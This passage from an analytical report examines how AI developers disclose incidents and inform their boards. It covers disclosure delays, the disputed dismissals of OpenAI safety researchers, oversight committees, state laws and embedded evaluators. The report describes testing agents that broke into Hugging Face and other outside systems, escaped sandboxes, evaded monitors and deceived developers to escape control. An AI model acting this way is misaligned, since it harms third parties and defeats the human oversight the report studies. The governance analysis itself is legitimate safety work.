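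Google and Meta, by contrast, earn most of their money from advertising, so an embarrassing test result would hardly affect this year's revenue at either company. Both are still spending heavily to compete in AI. Meta and Google's parent company are publicly listed, but their founders hold enough votes to ignore an unhappy investor.

The delays don't match these differences. Google took about four months to confirm its May incident, though it had no upcoming listing to protect. Anthropic disclosed its breaches three to four months after the earliest one, when it had strong reason to look safe to investors. The Medicare breach became public after a little over three months. Commercial incentives could also explain Anthropic's promptness, because a company about to sell shares is safer disclosing an incident before the sale than having investors discover it afterwards. Since these incentives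 could explain either a quick or a slow disclosure, the delays are little evidence that they affected the timing.

These totals also combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to disclose it. A wish to hide bad news can delay only disclosure, although a small monitoring budget can delay detection. The published dates for Anthropic, Meta and Google do not show how long each step took.

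Comparing OpenAI's own incidents is more useful, because its ownership was the same in each. It told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the break-in. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which had not noticed the breach, and disclosed the wiki incident only after the press did. This again roughly fits the rule about delay. However, the Hugging Face attack was also the most serious of the three, and a company with honest priorities would also have dealt with it first. The Medicare email is further evidence against concealment, because OpenAI reported a breach it could probably have kept secret.

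With four companies and six cases, almost any pattern could be due to chance. The companies differ in ownership, wealth, monitoring and the kinds of test they run, and one slow legal review could change the ranking. OpenAI's announcement in July probably affected when its competitors disclosed their incidents, so the cases are not independent. Even a clear pattern would show only how long the public and the victims waited to be told, and directors may have heard much earlier.

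### The incidents that nobody disclosed

The table can include only incidents that became public, which makes secretive companies look better. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One discloses all ten, after 90 days each. The other discloses only the two that victims were bound to notice, after five days each, and never discloses the other eight. The average delay in the table would be 90 days for the open company and five for the secretive one.

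The table is certainly missing some cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and the public knows the names of only a few. The company called its six reports an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It has acknowledged some others only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, another public library of code. A developer with no entry in the table may have had no incidents, or may have had some that it failed to notice or did not disclose.

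Careful searching also makes a company look worse. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, and any old breach it finds and reports will count as a delay of many months, while a company that never looks will have no such delays on its record. Recent incidents make disclosure look faster than it is, because those with long delays aren't public yet. In early October, the public could know about a late September incident that a company had disclosed in two days, but not about one that it would disclose the following spring.

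A fairer comparison would start from each company's complete internal list of incidents, with the dates when staff noticed each one, managers graded it and directors heard about it. An outside auditor could then count the incidents that the companies never disclosed to anyone outside.

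## Employees who took safety concerns to directors or outside evaluators

Directors can still learn about an incident that the company never discloses, either directly from an employee or through a third-party evaluator such as METR, which examines developers' models or safety practices. Both routes bypass the managers who would otherwise shorten the report, which matters most when those managers have a launch or a share sale to protect.

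Managers can fairly object that an employee who goes around them may also give away secrets. This objection has come up in two disputes at OpenAI, one over a researcher who wrote to directors and one over three researchers who talked to outside safety organisations.

### Why developers guard their designs

A rival that learns how a new model works can skip many of the failed experiments behind it, and people try to steal this information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a reprint of Reuters reporting, describes two cases from 2026. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

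Directors must keep a design secret, so the risk of theft is a poor reason to withhold it from them. It is a better reason to limit what outside evaluators see. Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026 but told staff not to share the architectures, or internal designs, of its models.

Some safety concerns are about a model's design. An employee who thinks a new architecture will be harder to monitor can't fully explain the danger without describing the architecture, so a rule that keeps the design secret from rivals also limits whom the employee can warn.

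### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that the whole company could read. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and had also told the board, more than a year before the public learned of it. The executives did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

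Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that year in a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders. After a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of directors, who then pressed management about security. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board.

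OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relays a report that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI had told him that it was firing him rather than just warning him because of the security memo.

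OpenAI told the Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined. He says the incident that prompted him to write to directors happened while he worked there. Either the two sides are describing different incidents or one of them is wrong about the timing.

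The directors seem to have received both the news of the breach and the memo. The remaining dispute is whether management punished Aschenbrenner for giving them this information. The written warning would be the best evidence, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published it. If it criticised him for writing to the board, OpenAI could hardly defend it as protecting secrets, because the memo argued for tighter security and directors were entitled to read it.

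The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker. Reuters' sources said that even before ChatGPT, staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors, and that some employees concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. This could explain why OpenAI was slow to improve its security, but it doesn't explain the alleged warning, since managers anywhere may resent an employee who goes over their heads.

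Aschenbrenner may also have lost any protection the directors could give him, because by April 2024 Adam D'Angelo was the only outside director left from the board that dismissed Altman.

### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October 2026. The table lists the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them.

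| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given for dismissal | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other developers on keeping models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
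| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Korbak and Balesni had been worried about losing a way to monitor AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's monitors read this "chain of thought", and OpenAI's researchers used it to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

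Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, then wrote a proposal asking AI companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and that OpenAI then authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

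On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

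Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as one reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right, but investigators looking for a leak then cannot check what someone sent.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

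On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and other OpenAI safety bodies. They wrote that they had contacted outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models easy to monitor and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

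If the letter is accurate, some directors knew about the outside contacts before OpenAI dismissed the researchers, which would make it harder to accuse the researchers of working in secret. The directors still may not have approved every message or known that some would disappear.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covered. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and protects former staff.

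OpenAI said, according to KJZZ, that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the executive's inbox was not itself the problem. That leaves unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong, though it may have objected to how she used the access.

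### What neither side has documented

Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is private.

- OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, or said what information each of them mishandled. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned architecture.
- OpenAI has not said whether it found the source of The Information's story.
- The researchers say they received no written explanation, so there may be no record from the time of the dismissals to compare with OpenAI's later statements.
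- The researchers have not named the directors and executives with whom they discussed their outside contacts, and no director has publicly confirmed the discussions.
- Balesni has not published the authorisation he says he received to speak to Greenblatt.
- Neither side has published the Signal messages, and some of them may no longer exist.
- It is not publicly known whether any director or the SSC reviewed the dismissals before they happened.

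On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. It does not appear to have published a reply, and the SSC does not appear to have publicly answered the researchers' letter, though either could have replied privately.

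The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The researchers objected that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide problems, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### How to tell retaliation from protecting secrets

A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone and also be glad to lose a critic. Evidence that an employee broke a rule or had criticised the company therefore doesn't settle whether her dismissal was retaliation. A more useful question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed the same person for the same conduct if she had never raised a safety concern.

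The other employees questioned in the 2026 investigation would be the best comparison. The dismissals would look like retaliation if some of those employees had sent similar messages to outsiders about sales or recruitment and received only a warning, and like ordinary enforcement if OpenAI had dismissed everyone who sent such messages. OpenAI presumably knows which is closer to the truth, and could let an independent lawyer check without publishing anyone's messages.

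OpenAI's 2026 investigation began with a published story about a real commercial secret, which supports the company's account. Aschenbrenner said that a company lawyer first questioned him about his views on AI and his loyalty, and that OpenAI found the alleged leak afterwards, when it searched his files. An investigation that starts with a person and then looks for an offence is more suspicious, though only Aschenbrenner has publicly described the order of events.

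A clear written rule would also help OpenAI's case, especially if the researchers had read it. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation. A rule against discussing architecture would have been easy to apply to their conversations, but Korbak would have had to guess what a general warning about "sensitive information" covered.

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism before October. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it let him say so. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for slower development, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed the other signatories it employed. This is decent evidence that public criticism alone did not get people fired. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI punished people for working closely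 with outsiders, because few employees did so.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. OpenAI had a competitive interest in the designs. When METR was preparing to investigate the break-in, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. Competition therefore probably limited what the evaluators learned. But protecting a design from rivals is a legitimate commercial aim, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI used this protection to keep a safety problem from its directors.

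### Why colleagues may stay quiet either way

OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety organisations lost their jobs, but most of them probably don't know exactly why. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares. If the dismissals lead her to put the chance of being fired for talking to an evaluator at 2% instead of 0.1%, her expected loss from the conversation rises from $3,000 to $60,000. That loss is the same whether she fears a vindictive manager or an honest one enforcing a rule she doesn't understand.

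An employee may also become less willing to approach a director. The law generally protects reports made inside a company better than those made to private outside groups, but she may not know that. Aschenbrenner's account suggests that going to the board can be risky too, and she might hear his account from colleagues without hearing OpenAI's denial.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and no current employee has confirmed it under their own name. But frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against his claim. OpenAI could compare how many concerns staff raised with the board, evaluators and its hotline before and after October 2026, although a fall might also mean there were fewer problems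 to report.

OpenAI may find it hard to reassure people by explaining the dismissals, because publishing the details could expose it to lawsuits or reveal the secrets it says it was protecting. thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have made the company more cautious, since by his account OpenAI told him exactly why it was firing him and looked worse as a result. Clear rules on outside contact would avoid that problem, because OpenAI could publish them without discussing the three researchers.

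## Rules and channels meant to inform the board

An employee who writes to a director on her own initiative takes a risk, and the director may not learn of a problem unless someone is willing to take that risk. A written rule can require someone to report the same information routinely. OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments have adopted rules meant to improve oversight, but under most of these rules, reports go to a regulator or the public rather than to directors.

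### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025, they agreed not to object after OpenAI had made about 20 commitments.

Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

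This rule helps only once the directors know about a problem. If a vice-president shortens "used someone else's password" to "one environment issue, resolved" in her summary, directors who read it could follow the rule and still approve the launch.

The agreements also protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can now require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. A separate contract is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's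 safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

The chair also has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive whatever that board regularly receives, plus any other safety information it gets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rights. These rights prevent the company's board from withholding information about a danger from the committee. But they do not require managers to tell either board about an incident, and they set no deadline.

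The California memorandum specifies no penalty for breaking these promises, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It does provide for the attorney general's office to meet quarterly with senior company staff and twice a year with members of a nonprofit board committee. Officials can ask about incidents at these meetings, but like directors, they have difficulty knowing what to ask.

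### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee formally requested two delays, which is good evidence that managers send it material before a launch and wait for its answer. Not For Private Gain points out that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. Those details would show whether the committee found something managers had left out or wanted more time to review what they had sent.

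Critics have three main complaints about the committee and the board it belongs to.

The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and the company overlap. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can observe the company's board meetings without voting. He is well qualified to ask follow-up questions when an incident summary is vague.

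Nine of the 11 nonprofit directors still sit on both boards. This overlap doesn't keep safety information from them, and may even help them get it, since they hear what the company's board hears, but it does put their judgement at risk. A director who has just approved a sales forecast may find it hard to set the forecast aside when the nonprofit's board discusses an incident an hour later.

Critics also doubt that the committee has enough staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". So the committee's part-time members probably depend on the company's employees to explain test results. The California memorandum requires the company to lend the nonprofit the staff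 it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI has not said whether the committee has asked for any staff.

The third complaint is about directors' business ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. Such ties could make a director reluctant to delay a launch, although customers also suffer when a product fails. The ties are a reason to watch how directors respond to warnings, but they aren't evidence that any of these directors ignored or withheld one.

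OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It appears not to have published the first one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that a report later in the year would still be on time. The report could help directors if it disclosed when the SSC had learned of each incident, because they could compare those dates with what they remembered. The agreement doesn't require the report to include those dates.

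On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

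The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 is about what the public heard, and the directors may have known about all 80. But the Foundation's directors now have a strong reason to ask for the complete list. If the case gets as far as the parties exchanging documents, those documents could also show what the SSC received and when.

### Anthropic's trust and safety policy

Anthropic tries to protect its mission through the choice of directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board, as Anthropic explained in 2023. Christiano was one of the first trustees. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

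The Trust could replace directors who ignored warnings, but it cannot halt a release as OpenAI's SSC can. Its trustees also have less direct access to the test logs than the directors do. Anthropic promised to notify them of actions that could significantly change the company, which does not cover an agent escaping a sandbox. The Trust may therefore give directors more reason to act on a report without making them more likely to receive one.

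Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does more to inform the board. The May 2025 version required the executive in charge to update directors regularly on substantial breaches of the policy and overall trends. But a break-in during a badly configured test might not breach the policy, so those updates could omit it. The current version took effect in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which assess the company's models and safeguards. Anthropic said it would publish them every three to six months, with some redactions. Directors can compare a long public report with management's shorter account, but an incident three weeks before a launch may not appear in a Risk Report until the product is on sale.

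### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on the most advanced AI models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

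| Rule | Who must tell whom | How soon | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, staff concerns | The developer shares anonymous reports and its responses with officers and directors | At least once a quarter | No specific fine |
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | The developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, models used internally | The developer sends that office summaries of its risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
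| EU code, serious incidents | The developer tells the EU's AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act, safety incidents | The developer tells a New York state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

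Only the rule in the first row requires a developer to tell its directors anything. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Directors must receive both the reports and the developer's responses, so a manager's one-line summary would arguably not be enough. The developer does not have to share a report with a director or officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, which makes it safer to complain about a chief executive.

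This improves escalation and makes managers less likely to soften a report. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also believe either that the company has broken the law's AI rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw a coding agent copy data from another company's server might not meet either requirement.

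Reports can also reach the directors late, since delivery is quarterly. If the engineer reports a problem just after one delivery, the directors may not see it for three months. In the example with a launch three weeks away, customers would have been using the agent for more than two months by then. The $1 million fine covers failures to publish documents, report incidents or follow the company's own safety framework, not late delivery to directors. The law does let employees sue over retaliation, which matters more to someone deciding whether to report a problem.

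A developer may also have some control over which promises it can be fined for breaking. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 leaves it unclear what counts as violating a framework. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI wrote a weaker framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The stronger promise is harder to enforce because it is in the older document.

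The EU code deals more directly with the board's responsibilities. Developers that sign it agree to make the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. Someone must also assure that body that the company's risk management works. This should help with the last step, in which directors question a report, because it gives a particular group that job. The code sets no deadline for telling that group about an incident, and Meta has refused to sign it.

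RAISE sets the shortest general reporting deadline in the American laws, at 72 hours. These deadlines may still help directors indirectly, since a company's lawyers would probably want the board to know about an incident before the state did. But staff must first recognise that the incident is serious enough to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it might qualify only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade controls.

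Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor who compares the test logs with the board papers could find an incident that managers had graded too low, or one missing from a summary. This would fill a large gap in developers' own safety frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 a score of zero for internal audit. But an auditor usually reviews past events, and may find a misleading summary only after the directors have approved the release. The audit helps the directors most if the auditor sends the findings directly to them.

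On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the auditor reports to the committee without management editing the findings, directors would get a better summary of safety information and be better able to question it. However, the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty.

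### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, so they may see a problem before it reaches a manager's summary. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of work helps developers notice incidents, because a monitor will not raise an alarm about an agent that evades it.

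Anthropic later went further and promised METR "employee-like access." Hindustan Times reports that this access includes office space, hardware and internal tools, but not model architectures.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI had already run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

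| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI could tell | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
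| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These details come from the companies' announcements, thezvi's commentary, and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the information a director would most need.

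The rules on talking to staff matter most for escalation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot use the team to bypass her manager without OpenAI knowing, and after the October dismissals she may not try. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

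*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights that give Apollo a useful defence against selective silence. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something or redacts evidence, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If the directors read the report and ask what is missing, a public note that OpenAI has withheld something removes the protection that silence gives management in Dye's model.

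Evaluators may also soften their findings if they depend on a developer for money. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, but press accounts of the November agreements give few details about payment. Goodfire is a commercial company, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

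Published accounts of the November agreements describe reports to the public and to OpenAI's researchers, but none to the SSC. Apollo will publish two reports, so the directors can eventually read its conclusions. They would learn more, and sooner, if they received a draft before OpenAI requested redactions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. If so, that would be a good reason to send them to the SSC.

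### Whether internal reporting systems work

The best large study of internal reporting covers ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of listed US companies made through systems run by NAVEX Global, a supplier of whistleblower hotlines. They compared how heavily each company's staff used its system with the lawsuits and government fines the company later faced.

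Companies whose hotlines received more reports tended to have fewer legal problems. An increase in hotline use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ from one another, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Heavy use may therefore mean that employees trust the hotline and that managers fix problems before anyone sues, rather than that the company is badly run.

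The study does not prove that the reports caused the improvement. Well-managed companies may both receive more reports and break fewer rules, and the study's adjustments for other differences between companies may not account for this. Many of the reports also concerned problems such as harassment, which an employee can usually recognise more easily than a dangerous AI model. The study also measured how much staff used the systems, not whether directors read the reports. It supports opening a channel like SB 53's, but offers little evidence on whether quarterly delivery to directors makes such a channel work better.

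### The risk of burying directors in reports

More reporting could make directors less informed. If OpenAI had sent the SSC five pages on each of the 80 incidents that California alleges, its part-time members would have had 400 pages to read. A manager who wanted to hide a warning could put it deep in the papers and expect nobody to read that far. Legal risk can make the papers worse as well as longer, because vague, reassuring reports like Boeing's can help directors in court.

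These are good arguments against sending directors everything. They are weaker against quickly reporting a few kinds of incident, defined by facts rather than by a manager's severity grade. A developer could require same-day notice to the SSC or its equivalent whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or gains administrator control of an internal one, and whenever testing resumes after either. Staff could still argue about whether an agent had permission, but they would have less room for judgment than when choosing between "medium" and "high". Under such a rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the compromised software store on 5 July 2026, two days before testing resumed.

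Other incidents could go on a dated list, with one line each and a link to the original report. Directors could pick a few at random and ask an engineer who worked on each one what happened. A manager could still write "one environment issue, resolved", but would not know which entries a director would open.

Boeing's 24-hour target for telling directors about serious incidents suggests that boards can be told quickly. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Forwarding the most serious alerts to Kolter and Christiano would take a few more minutes, and nobody would have to decide how to summarise them.
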